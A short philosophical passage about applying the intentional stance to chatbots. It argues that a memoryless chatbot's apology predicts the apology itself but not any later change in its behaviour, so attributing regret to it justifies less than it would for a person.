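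The other expectations also need to be justified separately. A chatbot that apologizes for a mistake and promises to be more careful behaves as the intentional stance predicts. When a person does this, we also expect her to be more careful next week. But a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh has no record of its promise, so attributing regret to it predicts the apology but not any later behavior. A user may well be justified in saying that the chatbot believes it made a mistake, but he needs evidence from a later conversation to say that it will take responsibility for the mistake. Until then, he would do better to rely on whoever sold him the service.
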